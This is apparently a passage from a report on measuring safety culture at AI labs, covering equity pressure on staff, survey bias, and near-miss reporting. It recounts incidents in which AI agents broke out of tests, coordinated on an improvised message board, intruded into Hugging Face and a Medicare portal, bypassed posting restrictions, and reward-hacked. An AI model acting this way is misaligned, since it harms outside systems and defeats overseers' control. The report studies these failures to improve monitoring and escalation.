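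OpenAI told Vox that it did not cancel equity over an unsigned agreement. People close to the company thought this was a new policy, but when Piper asked, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it but should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement.

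Vox then obtained internal documents. Gizmodo reports that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the papers containing the equity provisions. Business Insider reports that the non-disparagement language had been standard since 2019, that some people had seven days to sign, and that OpenAI resisted when at least two asked for more time. Kwon apologized to staff and said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

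OpenAI soon withdrew the terms. It said it was telling former employees who had signed the standard agreement that their vested equity was safe and that they were released from the promise not to criticize the company. The release covered one-sided agreements, so those in which both sides had made that promise presumably stayed in force. Outsiders could not easily check that everyone had been told, because anyone still bound by the terms could not say so.

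If OpenAI's account is right, it never canceled anyone's shares, so a count of cancellations would have stayed at zero even though the threat alone could have kept people quiet. In June 2024, current and former lab employees signed an open letter about safety that contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that agreements the signers had already made may partly explain this.

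The episode probably also damaged employees' trust in management's promises, including any promise that a survey is anonymous. In an April 2025 court filing described by Fortune, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov works at Anthropic, a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness. But an employee who believes him has little reason to trust OpenAI to keep survey answers confidential.

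### What staff have at stake now

OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Vox published its report. In November 2026 it was worth $1.25 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), and it plans to list on the stock market in 2027. The legal threat to vested shares has gone, but the shares are now worth far more. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that, after years of refusing, the company now lets current and former staff donate eligible shares to charity.

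Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts the average employee's holding at about $44 million. Holdings differ widely between early and recent employees, though, and the company's filing doesn't show how the shares are distributed. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) gives firmer totals from the filing. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Option holders could still lose the other $46 billion, or 39%, by leaving or getting fired.

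Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first results. From then on, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

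These rules keep staff exposed to the share price for months, which gives them a reason to avoid bad publicity. The rules may also help a lab share survey results with its staff. One purpose of the trading plans is to let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, since an employee who hears bad news can't immediately sell.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta hold shares in companies that also earn a great deal from advertising, so one AI model's reputation probably affects their wealth less than it would for OpenAI staff. A survey that compares labs should therefore record what kind of equity respondents hold.

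Employees have little financial reason to lie in a survey, even though a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the average employee about $440,000 on paper. If 60% of staff answered, one person's answer would change the overall score by only 0.03 percentage points, so lying would not protect their shares. Their equity more likely affects what they believe, because people whose wealth depends on a company have a motive to think it is careful.

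Wealth could also make people more candid. An engineer with $10 million in shares that nobody can take back can afford to lose her job, while a colleague who joined five months ago may have nothing yet. Anthropic could measure this effect because new employees' shares start to vest after six months. An outside survey firm could compare the answers of people who joined five months ago with those of people who joined seven months ago, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

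Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, a net gain of roughly 200 a month. If 120 people from each group responded and about 80% gave favorable answers, the comparison could detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. Pooling several surveys would make it more precise.

### Private and public opinion after Jacob Coxon's resignation

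Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in a post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues shows how far private and public opinion can differ. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google held similar discussions in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Coxon said in his resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in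 public but express fear in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed the thread in Croatian.

The messages don't show how common these opinions are. People choose which chats to join, so "all" may have meant a few dozen like-minded colleagues among thousands. Some staff also spoke publicly without resigning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made public statements that week.

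Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". This fear is partly about what colleagues will think, and it can fade quickly once others speak. A lab that ran the same survey on September 7 and September 14 might have had quite different results without any change in its safety practices. Labs should therefore note major public events next to their survey scores, and be wary of any trend that starts or ends in the week of such an event.

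Coxon's case also shows that the usual survey questions can miss worries about the future. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". If a survey had asked him in August whether his team cut corners, he could truthfully have said no, and the lab would have counted one of its most prominent critics as satisfied. A lab could add a statement such as "If a competitor were about to release a stronger model, we would still finish our safety tests." This example is untested, and the answers would be predictions, but they would at least record the worry.

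### Six biases and what reduces them

The cases so far involve several different biases, which need different remedies.

| Bias | How it could distort a survey | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of identification | Critics give neutral or favorable answers, or skip questions | An outside host, minimum group sizes, randomized response |
| Legal fear | Staff leave out anything a confidentiality agreement might cover | A signed waiver that names the survey |
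| Financial stake | Shareholding staff give the company the benefit of the doubt | Questions about specific events, comparisons around vesting dates |
| Loyalty | Staff protect their colleagues or a mission they believe in | Questions about specific events, checked against records |
| Self-selection | Either critics or contented staff are more likely to respond | A high response rate, a follow-up of people who did not respond |
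| Loss of critics | The score rises as unhappy people leave | The same questions for leavers |

Anonymity reduces employees' fear of being identified and some of their legal fear. It does much less to reduce bias from loyalty or a financial stake, because an employee who wants the company to look good can still give flattering answers anonymously. Loyalty may be especially strong at labs whose staff think a competitor would be more reckless. Coxon described this belief at Anthropic, along with "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

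The biases can also work in opposite directions, and a lab can't assume that they cancel out. Fear of identification usually makes survey results look too favorable, but self-selection could make them look too critical if angry people are the most likely to respond.

### The Movchan Agency survey

A survey that Movchan Agency published in October 2026 seems to measure this silence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. If those two percentages apply only to people who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents cited fear of losing equity (0.82 × 0.40 = 33%).

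These figures can't be assumed to hold for frontier labs, because "AI workers" could mean people who train frontier models or people who add a chatbot to a shopping website. Suppose the agency surveyed 1,000 people, of whom 20 worked at frontier labs. The overall figure would be 82% if 84% of the other 980 had kept quiet, even if none of those 20 ever had.

How the agency recruited respondents matters just as much, because a survey that recruits through social media posts about silenced AI workers will mostly reach people who have been silenced. Whoever paid for the survey may also have wanted a striking figure to attract customers or press coverage. Readers can't use the headline percentages to make estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic without also knowing who the respondents worked for, how the agency recruited them and who paid.

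The question is also very broad, since it covers concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy". It would count an engineer who once kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales presentation as silent, along with one who ignored a dangerous agent. The question also has no time limit, so experienced staff have had more chances to keep quiet than new ones.

Still, the question is about something people did, and an AI lab could use a narrower version: "In the past six months, did you have a safety concern that you chose not to raise?" The answer options should separate people who raised every concern, people who withheld at least one and people who had none. Otherwise a team with no concerns would look the same as a team that raised every concern it had.

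### What non-response can hide

Suppose 60% of a lab's staff respond to a survey and 80% of them say they feel comfortable raising safety concerns. Those comfortable respondents make up 48% of all staff (0.6 × 0.8), so the true share is 48% if everyone who didn't respond is uncomfortable and 88% if they are all comfortable. The lab would probably announce the 80%, but its data alone are consistent with any share in that range.

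The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't respond, and surveying a larger company doesn't narrow it. In GovAI's survey of experts, for example, Schuett and colleagues found average support of about 85% among the 51 people who replied, but the average for all 92 people invited could have been between 47% and 92%. At the FAA, about a quarter responded and nearly half of them were critical, so the true share of critics could have been between about 12% and 87%.

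The extremes are unlikely, and a lab can narrow the range by having an outside interviewer contact a random sample of the people who didn't respond. If three-quarters of them answer and half of those are comfortable, the range shrinks to between 63% and 73%. With only 30 follow-up answers, sampling error adds about five points at each end, but the range is still far narrower than 40 points. Random selection is essential because a lab that waits for late replies will again hear from people who want to talk.

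These ranges hold only if every respondent tells the truth. In the original example, if one in ten of those who said they were comfortable was not, the range would fall to between 43% and 83%. A high response rate can make this problem worse. If managers chase staff until 95% respond, some of the extra answers will come from people who would rather not have taken part and who choose the safest option.

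### Randomized response

Randomized response lets people answer a sensitive question truthfully without revealing their own answer. In the forced-response version, each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether it came from the person or the die.

The lab can still estimate the true share of yes answers, *p*, because the expected observed share is 1/6 + (2/3)*p*. If 40% of staff answer yes to "In the past six months, I chose not to raise a safety concern," subtracting the one-sixth of answers expected to be forced yeses leaves about 23.3%, and dividing by two-thirds gives an estimate of 35%.

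The forced-response design is less precise than a direct question because a third of the answers contain no information. With 200 respondents and a true share of 35%, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 42% for a direct question and about 25% to 45% for the forced-response design. The lab would need about 475 respondents to match the direct question's precision. In a team of eight, the margin of error would be about 50 percentage points either way, so the method suits a whole lab or a large division.

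The protection is also partial. In this example, a person who answers yes has a 73% chance of having withheld a concern, up from 35% before anyone saw the answer. If the die forced a third of people to say yes and another third to say no, that chance would fall to 52%, but the margin of error with 200 respondents would be about 21 points.

Respondents may also break the rules. An engineer who has never withheld a concern may not want to say she has, even when her roll requires it. If a quarter of those who roll a 1 answer no instead, the estimate falls from 35% to 29%. Respondents should roll a physical die and answer on paper, since their employer could record a virtual roll.

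### Small teams and outside hosts

Most surveys protect small groups by withholding those groups' results, as the Baker Panel did for groups of fewer than 15 people. In a July 2026 survey of workers in India, Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its company comparisons, according to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*.

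At an AI lab, a reporting minimum of 15 would exclude many teams from the results. The minimum should apply to the number of responses, so with a 60% response rate a team would need 25 members to be included. A lab can combine similar teams to reach the minimum, though this may hide one bad team's results among those of several good ones.

A minimum group size for publishing results doesn't always protect people either, because readers can subtract one published result from another. Suppose a department of 24 contains a team of 16 and a team of eight, and everyone responds. The lab hides the smaller team's result but reports that 15 people in the department feel comfortable raising concerns, including 14 on the larger team. Readers can work out that only one of the eight people on the smaller team feels comfortable. The lab could prevent this by publishing only the department's result.

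Unanimous answers also undermine anonymity. If all 15 members of a team say that their manager ignores safety concerns, the manager knows what each of them said. The host could report such a result only as "more than 80%", which still shows that the concern is widespread but leaves some doubt about each person's answer.

The content of a written comment can identify its writer. If only four people knew that a monitor had failed during a particular training run, a comment about the failure must have come from one of them. Comments were the most informative part of the FAA survey, so deleting them would waste good evidence. An outside host could instead paraphrase them and remove dates and project names before the lab sees them.

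The host should keep the raw answers and give the lab only tables that meet the agreed limits. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes how outsiders found significant worries among workers at some leading labs for a 2024 report commissioned by the US government. But collecting worries from people willing to talk doesn't show what percentage of staff share them. To measure that, the host needs a full staff list, which only the lab can provide.

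A survey host paid by the lab may want its contract renewed, and nonprofit hosts can have conflicts of interest too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, depends on a $36 million grant, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. This doesn't mean Redwood's findings are biased, but a funder whose money comes from AI shares could lose money from a damaging survey. The host should therefore disclose its funding and agree on the questions and publication terms before any results come in.

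### Leavers and legal waivers

A lab's survey score can improve because its critics leave. Suppose 140 of 200 employees feel comfortable raising concerns, a score of 70%. If 30 of the 60 who don't feel comfortable resign, the score rises to 82% (140 out of 170) without anyone changing their mind. Asking the 30 who left the same question and including their answers would bring the score back to 70%.

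Anthropic may see this effect in 2027. Andrew Benson, who runs the private-share marketplace Hill, said that Anthropic's rising value had discouraged people from leaving, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). Once staff can sell most of their shares, some critics who stayed for the money may leave. A survey late in 2027 could then look better than one in January even if the safety culture had not improved. To check for this, an outside host could compare only the people who answered both surveys, matching their responses by a code that each respondent makes up and the lab never sees.

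Former employees aren't neutral either, even if they no longer fear a manager. Many still own shares in their old employer. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" at Stanford in November 2026 but at first refused to give them up, saying, "I like money, bro". Days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organizations. Other former employees join a competitor or hope to return, and Coxon said he might go back to a lab. The host should contact everyone who left, including people who moved for family reasons, and ask what happened in specific cases.

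Former and current staff need to know that answering is legally safe. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but an employee can't easily tell whether it covers a survey answer, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made staff more cautious. The lab should therefore sign a waiver before the survey starts. The waiver should name the survey's host, cover confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, apply to former employees, and guarantee that no answer can affect anyone's equity. It can exclude technical details that would help someone steal a model, since a survey of safety culture doesn't need them.

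The waiver should also let people say that an agreement exists. Before OpenAI released its former employees, a host could have asked them, "Has an agreement with your employer ever stopped you from discussing a safety concern?" Those who had signed the exit agreement could not have answered yes without breaking it.

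## The Hugging Face intrusion: reports of unexpected model behavior as near misses

Researchers can use surveys to ask staff whether they would report unexpected model behavior. OpenAI's staff encountered several real cases in the weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI has since published what staff did about them. These cases were near misses at the time. A lab can count its near misses, measure how quickly it responds to them, and test how many it overlooks.

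### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI published its account of the intrusion in a technical report in August 2026. The company had turned some safeguards off while running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents found flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software, and used the server to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face with the help of credentials that people had exposed online.

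OpenAI's staff saw part of this in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. An internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

On June 27 a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The responders apparently didn't discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server a day earlier.

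The agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and began fixing the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again on July 8.

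The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI publicly named its own models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on July 19, responders stopped the ExploitGym runs within six hours, and a day later they found the link to Hugging Face.

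OpenAI's staff and tools detected quite a lot, but no one who could stop the tests had all the information. A survey that asked the team in May whether it felt free to speak up might not have revealed this problem, because the team may have spoken up to someone who didn't see why the information mattered.

The decision on June 27 may also have looked reasonable at the time. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so it is supposed to produce some strange network activity. OpenAI admits, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the on-call staff fairly, an assessor would need to know how many similar alerts they had dismissed that spring and how many of those had been harmless.

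METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms how large an attack the responders faced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own response, so the account of who knew what at OpenAI relies on the company's own statements.

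### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended the automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions, and wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. An assessor can check whether the rule works by taking every severe alert from the past three months and counting how often the teams either ruled out a real problem or paused within the half hour. Responders who dislike pausing could call everything a false alarm, so someone else should re-examine a sample of those decisions.

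OpenAI is also writing severity levels for model behavior and specifying who decides to pause or resume. Unauthorized coordination between agents is one of the triggers for these levels. If they had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have had a category to report it under.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a monitor that engineers improve after studying an attack should do well on that attack, and the next attack may look different.

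### How long detection and disclosure took elsewhere

OpenAI found another intrusion much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government released in November. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

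OpenAI attributed the last four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had also sent its email to a mailbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Recipients can therefore add to a delay too, so a lab should record when someone confirms that they have read the warning.

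OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder incident. OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen and used the results. After this and similar incidents, the company paused internal access to the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. OpenAI's account doesn't give the date of the post or the date staff noticed it, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the delay.

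OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. It published this on July 20, the day its responders linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because one concerned internal use and the other evaluations. Still, the lack of observed cases is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI looked for them thoroughly.

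Anthropic disclosed three breaches on July 30, the earliest from April. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic has said it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run.

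The first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed a fourth breach, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR and reported it in a later assessment of its models' behavior. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because further analysis showed that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

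| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognized it | Delay | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | 9 days from the start | July 20 to Hugging Face, July 21 to the public |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | Up to 54 days | September 10, to Services Australia |
| GitHub post (OpenAI) | Not published | Not published | Unknown | July 20 |
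| Earliest of the first three breaches (Anthropic) | April | Between July 23 and July 30 | About three months | July 30 |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | About seven months | After August 31 |

These delays can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's longest delay more than doubled when it kept searching, and a lab that had stopped after the first review would look faster. A published detection time should therefore come with a description of what the lab searched and how far back it went. The denominator of any incident rate should also include tests built by outside partners, since all four of Anthropic's breaches happened in such tests and a lab that counts only agent activity on its own computers would leave them out.

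### Anthropic's rollback and its review of training environments

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes some other problems that Anthropic caught early. In February, staff noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and changed the tasks that had taught the model this behavior.

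A rollback like this is good evidence about safety culture because someone had to notice odd comments in code, report them, and persuade the people in charge to lose three days on an important model. A culture survey couldn't have shown this nearly as well. But Anthropic chose to publish this example a month after disclosing its breaches, and outsiders can't tell how often staff asked for a rollback and didn't get one.

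By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model practices on, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A lab can measure how often this happens by having a second reviewer re-examine a sample of dismissed warnings without knowing the first decision. If ten out of 50 turn out to be correct, about 20% of dismissals were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%.

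Unlike most leading indicators, the number of flawed environments has some experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. It misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models and more than the same model before this training. The experiment used an unusually high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't show how much danger a few of them would add to an otherwise sound collection.

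OpenAI's experience also supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and its creators had suggested that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Before a long run, a lab could therefore count the tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable. This measure would be available before any agent misbehaved and would not depend on anyone's candor.

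While Anthropic was repairing its training environments, it did not know that a model had broken into an outside company in January. Its checks of outside evaluations were much weaker than its checks of training. An average across the whole lab would have hidden this difference, so report counts should be broken down by type of work.

### How aviation persuades people to report

Airlines also had to learn to collect reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew descended too early, and everyone on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

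The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A year later NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential but not anonymous. Reporters put their names on a detachable strip of the form so that an analyst can phone them to ask what happened. NASA then returns the strip and keeps no record of the name. An AI lab would benefit from the same arrangement, because a short written report of strange model behavior will often leave out something that an engineer could explain in two minutes.

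Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will generally not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot filed a report within ten days, which the pilot can prove with the returned strip. The protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to people with a recent violation on their record. Pilots who make an honest mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it quickly.

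A lab could promise that an honest mistake reported within ten days will not affect anyone's bonus, equity or performance review. The promise would cover an engineer who forgot to switch a monitor back on, but not one who disabled it to save time. An outside organization would need to receive the reports and remove names. Reporters would still be easier to identify than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar routes.

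Lawsuits and investigations are another obstacle to reporting near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. A candid report about a near miss could later be used as evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer that employees not write one. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. AI labs don't appear to have similar protection.

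ASRS also isn't built for emergencies. An engineer who sees agents breaking out of a test should page someone immediately and can file the confidential report afterwards. That report is still useful because it can include details the engineer might leave out of an official incident log, such as a manager's reluctance to stop the run.

NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

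### Edmondson's hospital study

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in the study behind her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She joined a larger project on medication errors at two hospitals and surveyed the staff of eight units about their teams. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected better teams to make fewer errors.

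She suspected that the better teams had higher recorded error rates because they were more willing to talk about their errors, not because they made more of them. A researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, interviewed staff and judged how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their recorded error rates. Nurses in the more open units described errors as normal and worth discussing, while staff in others expected to get into trouble.

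The highest unit had about ten times as many recorded errors as the lowest. A hospital director who rewarded low counts would have rewarded some of the units where people hid the most errors. But eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson couldn't observe the true number of errors, so the open units may have made fewer, more or about the same number as the others.

An AI lab that starts a reporting system should expect the number of reports to rise at first. It should tell its board this beforehand, because executives who see reports triple within six months may otherwise conclude that the models have become much more dangerous.

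### Four indicators

A lab that collects reports of unexpected model behavior can calculate at least four indicators from them. The table applies each indicator to the Hugging Face intrusion if OpenAI has published enough information to do so.

| Indicator | Calculation | At OpenAI, May–July 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report rate | Reports of model surprises per million hours of agent activity | OpenAI has published neither number | It rises with more danger and with more candor |
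| Share found by staff | Incidents that the lab found before outsiders did, divided by all known incidents | Hugging Face found the intrusion first | Outsiders may never hear about most incidents |
| Time to escalation | Time from the first sighting or alert until someone who can stop the activity understands it | About six weeks or more after the sighting in May | Reports that never go any further drop out of the average |
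| Share closed with a fix | Reports that led to a tested change, divided by all reports | Agents were back online within two days of the July repair | Staff can fix one flaw and leave a similar one open |

The lab should count staff reports separately from alerts by automated monitors. A new monitor could produce thousands of alerts in a week, which would hide any change in what staff choose to report. The lab also needs a fixed rule for grouping events, since the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700.

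The share found by staff depends heavily on whether we count incidents they found only after another incident prompted them to look. Adding a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, brings the number of known incidents to eight. Outsiders found that one and the Hugging Face intrusion, and the developers found the other six (75%). However, Anthropic found its four breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and OpenAI's review that found the Medicare breach apparently also followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Only the GitHub post seems to have been found by the developer without such a prompt (13%). A lab should report both percentages.

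The lab should publish the median escalation time together with the number of reports that nobody has escalated, because the median leaves those reports out. If staff file 20 reports, escalate ten of them within a day, and never escalate the other ten, the median is still under a day. Some of the unescalated reports may not have needed escalation, so a reviewer should read a sample of them.

### Correcting the count with planted tests

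None of the four indicators shows how many events the lab missed. Planted tests give a way to estimate this. If staff report a known share of the planted anomalies, the lab can assume that they report the same share of real ones:

*estimated events = reports ÷ share of planted tests that staff caught*

Suppose lab A files 40 reports in a year and catches 16 of 20 planted tests, or 80%. Lab B files ten reports and catches two of 20, or 10%. Dividing reports by the catch rate gives 50 events at lab A (40 ÷ 0.8) and 100 at lab B (10 ÷ 0.1), so lab B probably had twice as many events even though it filed a quarter as many reports.

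Dividing by agent activity can widen the gap. If lab A's agents ran for 10 million hours and lab B's for 5 million, lab A had five events per million hours and lab B had 20. The order reverses if only reports are counted, with four per million hours at lab A and two at lab B.

With only 20 tests each, these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for lab A's catch rate is about 56% to 94%, which implies between 42 and 71 events. Lab B's is about 1% to 32%, which implies between 32 and more than 800 events. The tests show quite firmly that lab A notices a larger share of its events than lab B does, but not that it had fewer events. If each lab ran 100 tests with the same catch rates, the ranges would narrow to about 46–56 and 57–204 events. They would barely avoid overlapping, even without allowing for chance in the number of reports.

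The method assumes that staff are as likely to notice planted events as real ones, and as willing to report them. If planted events are twice as easy to notice as real ones in both labs, the true numbers are 100 and 200, double the estimates, and lab B still has twice as many. The comparison fails when the assumption is wrong in only one lab. If lab A's staff have learned to recognize planted events and catch only 40% of real ones, lab A had 100 real events, the same as lab B.

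To keep the tests realistic, a lab can base them on real incidents, vary them and have someone outside the team design them. It should place them in copied records or an isolated system so they can't cause harm. The lab should also remove duplicates and false alarms from the reports before dividing. If ten of lab A's 40 reports turn out to be ordinary bugs, its estimate falls from 50 events to about 38.

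Anthropic has unintentionally run something similar to a planted test. After finding the fourth breach, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known breaches again and no others that were as severe. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such breaches would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unknown fifth would be.

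A test that stopped at detection would have missed the main weakness at OpenAI. The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders investigated it, so both would have passed. A better test would follow a planted case through to a decision and record separately whether someone noticed it, told people outside the team, reached a person who could stop the run, and got it stopped. OpenAI plans to test its detection with automated probes. It could test its on-call staff similarly, for example by sending them a disguised version of the June 27 alert.

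### Near misses in the EU Code and California law

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act, mentions near misses in two places. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report on a model when it has reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after serious incidents or near misses involving that model or a similar one. Under Measure 9.2, the information about a serious incident includes any related patterns found by monitoring the model on the market, such as data on near misses.

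The Code therefore gives labs a reason to keep near-miss records but doesn't require them to regularly report a count to regulators. A company can keep a near miss to itself if it changes nobody's view of the model and no serious incident follows. The people who decide whether their view has changed may also be the ones who would have to delay a launch.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must instead report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get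 around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

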